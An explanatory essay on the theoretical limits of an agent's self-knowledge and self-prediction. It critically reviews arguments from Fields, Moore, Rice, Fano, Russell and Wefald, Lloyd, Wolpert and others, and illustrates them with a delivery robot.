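- It can't determine the size or input–output function of a measuring process in any other system.
- If we divide a system into two parts, neither part can determine the size or input–output function of the other's measuring processes.

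The proof starts from the claim that a process that reads m bits generally needs more than m components. For a simple decision tree, Fields and colleagues estimate that the number of components grows as m² log₂ m, or roughly 330 when m is ten. They conclude that the process reads too few bits to count its own components. They then argue that it can't work out how many bits it reads, since that would require knowing how it is built, and that without knowing the number of bits it can't work out its complete input–output function. It can't determine the functions of the system's other processes because it doesn't have access to all of their inputs. Processes in other systems, or in other parts of the same system, are separated from it by a boundary.

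For classical systems, Fields and colleagues derive the theorem from one that Edward Moore published in 1956. Moore's theorem is about a black box, which an experimenter can't open. She can only give it inputs and record its outputs. According to Fields and colleagues, the theorem shows that no finite series of finite-resolution measurements can determine the box's function. Suppose a lamp on the box lights up every time the experimenter presses a button. After 1,000 presses, she still can't rule out that a counter inside will keep the lamp off at press 1,001. Fields and colleagues apply this result to observers who experiment on themselves.

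They also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine what function a program computes, even from its code. So a system might have the code of one of its own measuring processes and still be unable to work out what function that process computes.

Fields and colleagues draw three corollaries. One part of a system can't deliberately switch a second part from one particular measuring process to another, because it can't tell which process the second part is using. It also can't identify the change in circumstances that made the second part switch, although it may notice from the second part's behaviour that something has changed. Finally, every physical system can receive inputs it can't predict, and adding layers of self-monitoring won't change this.

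Fields and colleagues conclude that self-models can only be heuristic (rough guides that aren't guaranteed to be accurate), that systems can learn them only under supervision from their environment, and that a system can't, in general, test its self-model by observation. They describe self-knowledge as fundamentally confabulatory, or made up to fill a gap.

### Weak steps in the proof

The mistake in the proof is to confuse the state of the components with their number. Recording the state of 330 on–off components takes 330 bits, but recording their number takes only nine. In general, recording the number n takes about log₂ n bits, so a process that reads ten bits could read how many components it has from a label.

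Fields and colleagues could reply that the system has to discover the number for itself, but it can do this by making its measurements in sequence. Suppose the robot stands in front of a mirror with its covers off and examines one component of its camera at a time, while a nine-bit counter keeps the total. It could reach 330 without having to represent all the components at once. The theorem concerns what a system can determine through a single process, and the counter is arguably a separate one. If so, the theorem does not show that the robot as a whole can't find out the number, though the robot might still be unsure whether it had seen every component.

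Moore's theorem raises the same doubt about hidden parts, but the doubt depends on not knowing how large the box is. Suppose the experimenter knows that the box has at most k internal states, and she can reset it at will. If two such boxes behave differently, some series of 2k inputs will show the difference, so she can determine the function by trying every series of that length. This is quick for a box with two states. If the box is the rest of the robot, with its 900 bits, then k is 2^900 and the tests would take far longer than the age of the universe. A bounded agent therefore couldn't determine the function this way, even though a known limit on size makes it possible in principle.

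Unlike Moore's experimenter, the robot can also look inside itself. Fields and colleagues treat every component as separated by a boundary from whatever reads it, so they consider the contents of the robot's memory just another input. But this input can be much more informative than the robot's outward behaviour. If the box with the lamp had a window onto its counter, the experimenter would not need 1,001 presses to discover the counter.

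Rice's theorem does not fill the gap. It rules out any single method that works for every program, but we can often establish what a particular program does, as with the three-line program that prints 63. The theorem also concerns machines with unlimited memory, whereas Fields and colleagues assume a finite system, which an outside observer with enough resources could in principle check exhaustively.

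Fields and colleagues apply the theorem to an artificial neural network that is learning, where a switch alternates between having the network process data and adjusting its connections. They argue that the network can't represent which mode it is in, and that sending it the position of the switch would have no effect because the signal would be constant within each mode. But a signal that is always 0 in one mode and always 1 in the other carries a full bit of information about the mode. If designers built the network to use that bit in its choices, it would have a very small self-model.

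Fields and colleagues rule out building a self-model from a system's own observations alone, but they do not deny that systems can have self-models. A manufacturer could give the robot an accurate circuit diagram, or a technician could correct the robot's estimate of its range whenever it was wrong. The resulting self-model could be very accurate, even if the robot could not have produced it without help.

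A system can test its self-model, though not completely. If the robot predicts that its battery will last three hours and it runs out after one, something is wrong with the self-model, the clock or the battery. A long run of correct predictions would not prove that the self-model was complete, just as 1,000 presses do not prove that a box has no counter. But models of everything else have the same limitation, as Fields and colleagues themselves argue, and people have still learned a great deal about batteries by testing them. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a robot's beliefs about its own battery are confabulated.

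### Which claims survive

The impossibility claim that best survives these objections is that an agent can't have a complete model of its present state if the rest of it varies by more bits than the self-model can hold. The rate-distortion function gives the minimum average error. If 900 bits vary freely and the self-model holds 100, an agent that used the self-model to state the value of all 900 would get at least 31 per cent of them wrong on average, or about 275.

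An agent that learns about itself only from its inputs and outputs can't be certain that its self-model is complete unless it has reliable information about its own size and enough time for exhaustive tests. The self-model can still be correct, and this limit does not apply in the same way to an agent that can inspect its own memory.

Broader claims about the limits of self-modelling fail. An agent can contain its entire source code, and it may be able to look up any bit of its memory when needed. Predicting its own behaviour is a separate problem, which neither ability guarantees it can solve. The size argument also allows an agent to know particular parts of itself exactly, such as the 100 bits that matter most for the robot's deliveries.

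## What a coarse self-model can and cannot tell

A robot whose self-model is too small to cover its whole state can still know a good deal about itself. We can measure this self-knowledge in bits as the mutual information I(X;M) between the robot's internal state X and its self-model M. But the number of bits doesn't determine which questions the robot can answer, since two bits about its battery don't help with a question about its motor.

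### Reports add nothing to the self-model

Suppose the self-model stores the battery's charge as one of four levels, and a technician asks for the exact charge. The robot can answer "63 per cent", but all it has to go on is "between 50 and 75 per cent", so the extra precision is a guess. The data-processing inequality makes this point in general. If a report R depends on the internal state X only through the self-model M, then

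I(X;R) ≤ I(X;M).

Once we know M, the report R adds no information about X, so M and R together carry exactly as much information about X as M does alone. R alone can't carry more than M and R together, so it can't carry more than M does. Working out a report in advance may save the robot time later, but the report won't contain anything about the robot that the self-model lacked.

The inequality doesn't apply if the robot has another source of information about itself. For example, it might run its motor for a second and listen before it answers. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a version for such cases, in which the limit is the combined information in both sources. A log of past readings can also help, because an hour of battery readings shows how fast the battery is draining, which a single reading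 doesn't.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Impossibility Results in AI* that no amount of data can distinguish two states if the process that produces the data gives the same output for both.

### Sixteen modes and four values

Suppose the robot is in one of sixteen internal modes, which combine four battery levels with four motor temperatures. All sixteen are equally likely, so it takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits to specify the mode. The self-model records only the battery level, which gives the robot two of those four bits.

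If someone asks for the exact mode, the robot can do no better than always report the same mode for each value of its self-model. It then reports only four of the sixteen modes and is right only when it is in one of those four, so its reports are correct at most 25 per cent of the time. The same limit holds for any other self-model with four values, whatever it records.

Fano's inequality gives a more general limit, which depends only on how much information a report carries. Let N be the number of possible states and P the probability that the report is wrong. Then

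H(X|R) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(N − 1),

where h is the binary entropy. Scarlett and Cevher explain the right-hand side as the uncertainty that someone would have to resolve after hearing the report. She could first ask whether the report is right, and the uncertainty about that is h(P). If it is wrong, at most N − 1 states remain. When all the states are equally likely, a simpler and slightly weaker form is

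P ≥ 1 − (I(X;R) + 1)/log₂ N.

For sixteen modes and two bits, the simple form gives a lower bound of 25 per cent on the error rate, and the full form gives about 29 per cent. Both are far below the true minimum for a four-valued self-model, 75 per cent, because the bounds also cover self-models that have more values but make mistakes. For example, a self-model with a value for each of the sixteen modes could be right 71 per cent of the time and otherwise be equally likely to show any of the other fifteen. It would also carry about two bits of information, although it would take up four bits of memory.

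| Self-model | Memory | Information about the mode | Exact mode correct | Battery level correct | Motor temperature correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery level only, never wrong | 2 bits | 2 bits | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| All sixteen modes, sometimes wrong | 4 bits | about 2 bits | 71% | 77% | 77% |

With the first self-model, the robot can always tell which of the four battery levels it is at, and each level covers four modes. If the modes are instead divided into four groups by motor temperature, the robot can only guess which group it is in. Scarlett and Cevher extend Fano's inequality to questions like these, where an answer only has to fall in the right group. In effect, the number of states drops from sixteen to four, so two bits can be enough.

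Many questions fall between these extremes. Suppose the robot can climb a ramp unless its battery is at the lowest level or its motor is at the hottest. It can climb in nine of the sixteen modes. A robot that knows only its battery level knows for certain that it can't climb when the battery is at the lowest level. At the other three levels it should answer "yes", which is right three times in four. Overall, its answers are right 81 per cent of the time. It can also report its uncertainty accurately by giving a 75 per cent chance instead of a plain "yes". A robot whose self-model was a single bit recording whether it could climb the ramp would always answer this question correctly, but that bit would be a poor guide to when to recharge.

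### How forecasts lose accuracy

Detail that doesn't affect the answer to a question about the present may matter for a forecast. Suppose background programs switch the robot's processor between two speeds, fast and slow. The self-model records the current speed but nothing about the programs. As far as the robot can tell, the speed changes at random in one step out of ten.

The robot forecasts that the speed will stay as it is. Let a_k be the probability that this forecast is right after k steps. A forecast that is right at one step is still right at the next if the speed doesn't change, and one that is wrong becomes right if it does. Therefore

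a_(k+1) = 0.9a_k + 0.1(1 − a_k) = 0.1 + 0.8a_k.

Since a_0 = 1, we get a_k = (1 + 0.8^k)/2. The table also shows how many bits of information the present speed gives about the future speed.

| Steps ahead | Forecast correct | Information about the future speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 bits |

If the programs follow a fixed schedule, a robot that knew the schedule could foresee every change, so all of the loss comes from hidden detail. A closed self-model has no such loss, because its present value predicts its next value as well as the full detail would. Its forecasts can still become less accurate over time if the changes really are random, but knowing more about the present would not improve them.

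The robot can make up for some of the lost detail by rechecking its speed. If it checks every two steps and assumes no change in between, its record is right 95 per cent of the time on average. The figure falls to 84 per cent if it checks every five steps and 72 per cent if it checks every ten.

In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) argues that every physical agent faces a limit of this kind. Fagan first uses a version of the size argument to conclude that some of the agent's exact physical states, or microstates, must look the same in its self-model. Fagan then argues that two such microstates can later lead to different states of the self-model, so an agent that has only the self-model can't be certain which state will follow. The limit comes from leaving out detail and does not require any paradox of self-reference.

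This second step works only if small physical differences eventually grow large enough to change the self-model. Fagan assumes that they do, because the agent's dynamics are chaotic or random, but this need not be true of everything a self-model records. A robot with a counter that advances by one every second can predict the counter's value, even though countless arrangements of its atoms correspond to each number. If the later difference is due to random motion, even exact knowledge of the present microstate would not have made the future certain. This argument does not depend on the preprint's speculative claims about quantum measurement and gravity.

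### The cost of finer resolution

A robot could reduce these errors by making its self-model finer, which takes one more bit of memory each time the number of modes the robot can tell apart doubles. Going from four values to sixteen takes only two more bits for one component, but 100 more for 50 components.

A finer self-model also takes more time to fill in. If each yes-or-no reading is wrong one time in ten, it provides at most about 0.53 bits of information. The robot then needs at least eight readings to identify one of sixteen modes with an error rate below 1 per cent, and the mode may change before the robot has taken them all.

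Recording a process can also disturb it. Suppose the robot's route planner takes ten seconds, and recording all its steps adds two more. The record describes a planner that takes twelve seconds. If the robot has to choose a route within eleven seconds, the planner will miss the deadline only when the robot is recording it. The robot could correct for a constant delay, but not so easily for one that depended on what the planner was doing. Recording only every hundredth step would delay the planner less but miss most of what it did.

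Even a monitor that leaves a process alone may take resources from it. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study how an agent should divide its time between solving a problem and metareasoning, which is reasoning about its own reasoning. The total time is

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm,

where t_e is the time spent solving the problem, t_m is the time spent on metareasoning beforehand, and t_mm is the time spent deciding how to divide the other two. An agent that wants to finish as soon as possible should continue metareasoning only while each extra second of it saves more than a second of problem-solving. There is a risk of regress here, since the agent might also have to decide how long to spend on that decision. Horvitz and Breese avoid it by working out the solution in advance as a formula. The agent then only has to insert a few numbers, which takes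 a short and fixed time.

One of their examples is a program that helps a doctor choose a treatment. Its answer improves the longer it runs, but the patient loses by waiting. In one version of the model, the value of acting after t seconds of problem-solving is

1 − e^(−kt) − c(t + t_mm),

where k measures how quickly the answer improves and c is the cost of each second of delay. If k = 0.1, c = 0.04 and t_mm = 0.01 seconds, the program should stop after 9.16 seconds, for a value of 0.23. If delay costs twice as much, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the value falls to 0.02.

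Here, k is the only fact about its own reasoning that the program needs, and a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose k is 0.2 but the program's estimate is 0.1. With the lower penalty for delay, it stops after 9.16 seconds instead of the optimal 8.05, and loses less than 0.005 out of a possible 0.48. With the higher penalty, the same mistake makes it stop too early and lose about 0.05 out of 0.23. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, by Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, describes a medical application of this sort of self-knowledge, in which an agent uses "incomplete characterizations of problem-solving performance" to decide how much effort to spend on a problem.

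### A limited budget for monitoring

Brcic and Yampolskiy argue that every agent with limited resources has internal processes it is unaware of. They define awareness of a process as observing it and having a model that predicts it. They assume that the agent's computing budget is finite and that every process uses at least some minimum of it. They also assume that information takes time to travel, that awareness of a process can lag behind it only by a limited time, and that we can draw an arrow from each process to every process it is aware of.

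Brcic and Yampolskiy first argue that no process can be aware of itself. Its awareness would be part of the process, so it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on without end, which would take infinite resources. They then use the budget, which allows only a finite number of processes. If no arrow points to some process, the agent is unaware of that process. If every process has an arrow pointing to it, they treat a connected group of processes as one larger process. By the first argument, this larger process can't be aware of itself, so they conclude that the agent is unaware of it.

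The argument works well when each monitor watches the one below it, because a finite chain has a last monitor that nothing watches. It is weaker when monitors form a loop, because two monitors could each check that the other was working, and every process in the robot could have a monitor. Treating the pair as a third process changes what counts as a process partway through the proof.

The first step is also doubtful, for the same reason as the regress of maps within maps. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves say that a model of a process should be simpler than the process. A monitor could therefore store a brief note about itself, such as how much of the processor it uses, without storing a note about the note. They describe their proof as a sketch and leave open whether loops of awareness are possible.

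Even if the theorem is correct, it guarantees only that at least one process goes unmonitored, and that process might not matter. For most agents, limited computing resources probably restrict monitoring more. Suppose a robot's 20 working processes use 80 per cent of its processor, and a detailed monitor for one process uses 2 per cent. The robot can then monitor ten processes in detail. If a rough monitor uses 0.5 per cent, the robot could instead monitor all 20 roughly and five of those in detail as well. Choosing between these arrangements requires knowing how much each kind of information would improve the robot's decisions.

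### Which facts about itself an agent should represent

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's theory of rational metareasoning offers a rule for such choices. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, an agent should choose computations so as to maximise the reward from its decisions minus the cost of the computations. Checking its own state is one kind of computation. For an agent with beliefs b, the value of a computation c is, in its simplest form,

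VOC(c, b) = E[max_a U(a|b′)] − max_a U(a|b) − cost(c).

Here U(a|b) is the expected value of action a given beliefs b, and b′ is the agent's beliefs after the computation. The first term is an average over the beliefs it might end up with. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the resulting rule that the agent carries out the computation with the highest value, and stops thinking and acts when no computation has a positive value. The theory builds on Howard's work on the value of information. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) extends that work from facts an agent learns from outside to facts it obtains by thinking.

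The robot in the earlier example must either try the ramp, where a failed attempt breaks the parcel, or call a porter. Let a delivered parcel be worth 10 points. If the robot doesn't check its motor, either option works half of the time and is worth 5 points on average. If it checks, it can try the ramp when the motor is cool, which works 80 per cent of the time and is worth 8 points, and call the porter when the motor is hot, which is worth 5. The motor is cool half of the time, so the average is 6.5 points, 1.5 more than without the check. The robot should therefore check if doing so takes 1 point off its score, which leaves a net gain of 0.5, but not if it takes off 2 points, which leaves a net loss of 0.5.

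The robot might also measure the motor's exact temperature. Suppose more than half of its attempts succeed at every temperature that counts as cool, and fewer than half at every temperature that counts as hot. Once the robot knows whether its motor is cool or hot, the exact temperature can't change its choice, so measuring it would only waste resources. On this theory, a fact about the agent is worth representing only if it could change what the agent does, and if the expected benefit of that change justifies the resources used.

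The rule can also help decide whether to keep a fact in the self-model permanently. If the robot loses 5 points a day by keeping a record of whether the motor is hot, and gains 1.5 points from the record at each ramp choice, the record is worth keeping when the robot faces at least four such choices a day.

The simple formula is myopic: it values each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards, which can make the agent stop too early. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds only if the motor is cool and the wheels are dry, and that each condition holds independently half of the time. Calling the porter is still worth 5 points. If the robot learns only that one condition holds, trying the ramp is also worth 5 points, so either check alone gains nothing. But if it learns that both hold, which happens a quarter of the time, it can earn 10 points instead of 5. Checking both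 therefore gains 1.25 points on average. If each check deducts half a point and the robot checks its wheels only when its motor is cool, the average deduction is 0.75 points. The plan gains 0.5 points overall, but a myopic robot would never start it because the first check gains nothing by itself.

Russell and Wefald's full definition avoids this mistake by assuming that the agent continues in the best possible way after each computation. Working this out is generally intractable, as *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes, so researchers use approximations such as the myopic formula. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* also credits Russell and Wefald with a method for doing part of the work in advance, which lets a system estimate the effects of individual computations efficiently while it runs. *Computing the Value of Computation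 for Planning* argues that some metareasoning can be better than either none or the full calculation.

The theory has also influenced how researchers think about human limitations. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes a paradox in which people seem error-prone to psychologists but impressively efficient to computer scientists. It suggests that both impressions are correct, because people have limited computing resources and have to balance the harm errors do against the effort of thinking. By the same reasoning, some gaps in a person's self-knowledge could be a sensible use of limited resources. But to show that a particular gap is sensible, we would need to estimate how much computing the missing knowledge would require and how much it would improve the person's decisions.

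An agent that uses the rule needs similar estimates about itself. The robot could estimate the value of the motor check only because it already knew how often its attempts succeed in each condition. If a bearing began to wear out for the first time, the robot would have no record of how a worn bearing affected its success on the ramp. It might assign no value to checking the bearing until several parcels had broken.

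## Limits on predicting one's own behaviour

A delivery robot with a good record of its past can often predict what it will do next. Details missing from its self-model make these predictions less precise, but even a robot with a complete self-model would face three other limits. A prediction can change the act it describes, and working it out can take as long as making the decision. If two agents try to predict each other, it may be impossible for both to be right. These limits are easy to confuse because each proof relies on something that does the opposite of what a predictor expects, but the proofs start from different premises.

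### A forecast that defeats itself

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, describe a predictor that has to announce how someone will vote in a referendum. Let P be the prediction, either 0 or 1, and let A be the vote, which takes place later. The predictor succeeds if P = A. The argument has two premises:

- The voter learns the prediction before she votes.
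- She always does the opposite of any prediction she learns about.

So A = not-P. The prediction is correct only if P = A, which would require P = not-P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts for it.

A circuit that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, would defeat the predictor just as well as the voter does, so the voter doesn't need any special kind of freedom. More knowledge doesn't help the predictor. Suppose it announces 0 whenever it can't find a correct answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the vote will be 1, but if the predictor announced 1, the voter would choose 0.

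An agent that predicts itself satisfies the first premise if its decision-making part can read the prediction. Suppose a robot's steering program turns the opposite way to whatever is in its forecast register, which contains "left" by default. No forecast the robot puts in this register can be correct. But while the register contains "left", the robot can know that it will turn right, and can correctly write "right" in a separate log that the steering program never reads. The argument therefore limits where an agent can record a correct forecast more than it limits what the agent can know.

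The second premise is also unusual. A robot given a forecast of its turn at a junction could always turn left, always turn right, follow the forecast or reverse it. The first three responses each have a fixed point, a forecast that remains correct after the robot reacts to it, and only reversal has none. Rummens and Cuypers expect that situations in which an act depends on its own prediction will generally have no solution, and they treat an agent that follows its forecast as an exception. But for a choice between two options, three of the four responses have a solution, which suggests the opposite.

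Some philosophers objected in the 1960s and 1970s that the outcome of the contest depends on speed. The predictor could secretly work out how the voter will react to its announcement, but the voter could discover this second prediction and react to it too, so whoever calculated faster would win. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the predictor has to commit to a prediction at a fixed time, early enough for the voter to respond. If it waited until the voter could no longer change her mind, it would hardly be predicting.

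### Right for an observer, not binding on the agent

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that any predictor has unavoidable limits on predicting its own future. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his three arguments are that a physical predictor can't describe its own act of describing and can't hold enough information about itself. These resemble the regress and size arguments about complete self-models. Rummens and Cuypers set both arguments aside because they want a limit that would hold even for a predictor with unlimited information and computing power.

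Popper's other argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He suggested that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of the information it will then have. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could respond to all such questions with an error message, and could easily predict that it would. The reply works because being unable to answer a question is different from being unable to predict one's own action.

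In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, argued that an agent does not have to accept a forecast of its own choice, even when an observer is right to believe it. Suppose a scientist examines a woman's brain and correctly predicts that she will order tea. The prediction is based on a brain that has not received the forecast. If she believed the forecast, her brain would change, and the prediction might no longer apply. The scientist might allow for this and find a forecast that would come true if she believed it. But she could still make that forecast false by disbelieving it, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that her choice is logically indeterminate for her until she makes it, even if her brain is a deterministic machine.

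Rummens and Cuypers object to the idea of truth behind this conclusion. On their account, MacKay counted a prediction as true only if it would remain correct whether or not the agent heard or believed it. Because actions depend on earlier events, including what people hear, no statement about a future human action would then be true or false, which they find implausible. MacKay's point about what the agent has to accept is more convincing than his point about truth. The woman may have no reason to treat the forecast as settled while she is deciding, but the scientist's unspoken forecast can still be true.

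Determinism is the claim that the state of the universe at one time, together with its laws, fixes everything that happens later. Rummens and Cuypers argue that the paradox leaves this claim untouched, and they distinguish two kinds of predictability to show why. External predictability concerns an imaginary observer outside the universe, whose forecasts have no effects inside it. Embedded predictability concerns a predictor that is part of the universe. In both cases, the initial state U₀ fixes the announced prediction and the act through some functions g and h:

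P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀).

An external observer makes a separate forecast P\*, which it can always set equal to A. In the referendum example, this observer would see that P = 0 and A = 1 and correctly forecast 1. An embedded predictor has no separate forecast to adjust. It succeeds only if P = A, and the universe has already fixed both values.

Embedded prediction can still work well when the forecast hardly affects what it predicts. An astronomer predicting Jupiter's position can safely ignore the tiny gravitational pull that her calculations exert on the planet. Rummens and Cuypers add that unpredictability is neither necessary nor sufficient for freedom. The reversing circuit is unpredictable in their sense but not free, and someone who has good reasons to help a neighbour mend a shed tomorrow can be both free and predictable.

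*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and argues that the paradox has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. Part of this disagreement is about whether a predictor has to tell the voter its forecast. The paradox doesn't prevent a predictor from making a correct forecast and keeping it in a sealed envelope. The task becomes impossible if the predictor has to tell her, but this is no more mysterious than being unable to speak aloud without breaking a silence.

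### Predicting a decision before making it

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives an argument that does not require the agent to hear a forecast or to be contrary. It has three premises:

- A computer could in principle simulate the physical process by which an agent decides, so we can treat the agent as a program that answers yes-no questions. Lloyd calls such a program a decider.
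- The prediction method must be general, which means that it has to work for every decider and every question.
- The method must not take more computing steps than the deciders are allowed.

*Free agency and determinism* (2021) states that the first premise idealises agents as Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing used to define computation.

Lloyd first considers deciders with unlimited time. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. It follows that no general method can predict whether a decider will reach a decision, or what the decision will be. Any given method must fail some fraction of the time, although better methods can make that fraction smaller.

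Real agents have deadlines, so Lloyd then counts silence after T steps as "no". Every decision is now computable, because one can run the decider for T steps and see what happens. The remaining question is whether a general method could get the answer within T steps itself. Lloyd uses a method of proof from Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that it can't. We start by numbering all the deciders and all the questions and listing the answers in a table, which might begin like this:

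| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | no | no | **yes** |

The diagonal reads "yes, no, yes". A new decider that reverses it would answer "no, yes, no", so it would differ from each of these three deciders on at least one question. The full table is infinite and contains every decider that works within the time limit. If a general method could find every entry within the limit, a new decider could use it to look up the diagonal and reverse it, also within the limit. The new decider would then have to be in the table, say as number 500. But its answer to question 500 would have to be the opposite of its own answer to question 500, which is impossible, so no such method can exist.

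The contradiction disappears if the new decider has more time. Lloyd notes that a computer can calculate the reversed diagonal in a number of steps that grows as T². If T is 1,000, that is roughly a million steps, up to a constant factor. The new decider is then too slow to be in the table, so it has no entry there to contradict. Computers with enough extra time can solve problems they can't solve with less, which is the idea behind the time hierarchy in computer science.

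Lloyd concludes that an agent can't generally know its decision without going through a process at least as involved as the decision itself. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows that any general prediction method must sometimes take longer than the deciders it predicts, but a particular decision may still be predictable more quickly.

Some of Lloyd's own examples are easy to predict. A thermostat has only two internal states, and anyone who knows the temperature and the setting can predict what it will do. Lloyd also describes eating lunch for years at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife knew exactly what he would order. He could presumably have predicted it too, by recalling his previous lunches instead of weighing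 the menu.

A robot can predict its own choice without simulating any of its deliberation. Suppose it spends 30 seconds every morning comparing the lift with the ramp, and has chosen the lift on 490 of the last 500 mornings. It can look up this tally in a fraction of a second and predict that it will take the lift. If the pattern continues, the prediction will be right 98 per cent of the time.

Some decisions have no known shortcut for the agent. Suppose a robot squares a number a billion times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number N, and turns left if the final result is odd. As far as anyone knows, the robot has to do the squarings one after another to learn which way it will turn, unless it knows the prime factors of N. A manufacturer who made N by multiplying two primes could work out the turn almost at once. So the time an agent needs to predict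 its own decision depends on what it knows as well as how it decides.

The theorem is also stated in terms of computational steps rather than seconds. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a brain faster than the brain works and so reaches the decision first. A robot could similarly send a copy of its route planner to a faster computer and get the answer before its own planner finishes. Running the same planner step by step on its own processor would save no time, because the copy would need at least as many steps as the original.

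### Two devices that predict each other

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves limits on prediction, observation and memory that don't depend on computing time or on what the laws of physics are. Wolpert starts with the set of all histories the universe could have under its laws. An inference device is a pair of functions on these histories, X and Y. The setup function X gives the device's configuration, including which yes-no question it has to answer. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

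A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, the device has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. A setup guarantees a correct answer if the answer is correct in every possible history with that setup. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion.

No device can infer itself, because it would need a setup in which it correctly answered the question "Is your answer to this question no?", and both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. This limit applies only to the answer the device is giving. Wolpert also proves that for any quantity that can vary, some possible device can infer it, so the limit doesn't prevent one part of a robot from reliably predicting what its wheels will do.

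Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Wolpert proved that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other. Suppose distinguishable robots A and B each have a lamp that they turn on to answer "yes" and leave off to answer "no". Someone asks A whether B's lamp is on, and asks B whether A's lamp is off. A is right only if the lamps match, and B is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong. If both could infer each other, each would have a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to its question. Because the robots are distinguishable, these two setups could occur together, and both answers would then be right, which is impossible.

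The proof assumes, in effect, that each robot's question can be chosen independently of the other's. Suppose instead that a controller always gives both robots the same kind of question. When it asks each whether the other's lamp is on, both are right if the lamps match, and when it asks each whether the other's lamp is off, both are right if the lamps differ. The robots can then infer each other perfectly, because the combination of questions that causes the contradiction never occurs.

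Wolpert also proves a theorem without this assumption, but it concerns a more demanding ability called strong inference. A device strongly infers another if, for any setup of the other device, it can force the other into that setup and also correctly answer either of two questions about the result. No two devices can strongly infer each other. If the number of setups is finite, this follows from counting. A device needs a different setup for each combination of a question and a setup of the device it infers, so each device would need at least twice as many setups as the other, which is impossible.

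Wolpert's limits hold even if a device answers after the event, and even if someone has programmed the correct answer into it. More computing power would not remove them. But they rule out only guaranteed correctness, so an agent may still be right most of the time. If coin tosses determine which question each robot gets, well-coordinated robots can both be right when the questions match, and one of them can be right when the questions differ, so three quarters of their answers would be correct. The theorem also allows one robot to predict the other perfectly, as long as the second can't do the same.

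### Complex behaviour and predictable behaviour

Wolpert's theorems apply to devices of any size, so they don't show how an agent's memory affects how predictable its behaviour can be. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, study this question by placing an agent inside a computational world. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours, but the world is computationally universal, meaning that patterns in the grid can carry out any computation.

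The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite part of such a world. It receives inputs, updates its internal state and produces outputs, and the world's rules determine each step. The size of its internal state limits its capacity. For example, an automaton with n bits of state that receives no new information must return to an earlier state within 2^n steps and then repeat itself. The world has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is.

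Lewandowski and colleagues measure how well such an agent keeps adapting by what they call interactivity. Let K(future) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's inputs and outputs over the next T steps, and let K(future | past) be the length of the shortest program that reproduces them when it also receives the record of the agent's past inputs and outputs. Then

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

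An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but its past contains most of the information needed to reproduce it. The table gives approximate values for a robot's next 1,000 turns, each left or right.

| Next 1,000 turns | K(future) | K(future \| past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left, as before | A few bits | A few bits | About 0 |
| New coin tosses | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits | About 0 |
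| Exact repeat of 1,000 earlier coin tosses | About 1,000 bits | A few bits | Almost 1,000 bits |

The robot needs about 1,000 bits of memory to store the earlier turns and repeat them without help. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that capacity limits interactivity in general. An agent with capacity C has a maximum interactivity between αC and C, apart from constants that don't depend on the agent, where α is a fraction below 1. An agent has to divide its capacity between producing complex behaviour and keeping that behaviour predictable from its past. In their proof of the lower bound, the agent uses the fraction α of its capacity to simulate a smaller automaton and the rest to store its history. With 1,000 bits and α = 0.3, it would have 300 bits for the simulation and 700 for the history.

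The proof of the upper bound assumes that the agent generates all of its own behaviour. This is true if the agent observes only its own actions, but the paper's definition of behaviour also includes inputs from the world. Suppose a building shows a very small robot a long series of random images, and later shows it the same series again. The second series is complex but easy to reproduce from a record of the first, so the robot's interactivity is high even if the robot remembers nothing. The upper bound therefore needs a further condition on the inputs.

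The proof of the lower bound is somewhat weak, because the agent has to search through possible futures and compare their complexity. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that an automaton can't calculate its interactivity exactly with its own resources. But the robot that repeats its stored turns shows that interactivity can grow roughly in proportion to memory, so this half of the claim is plausible.

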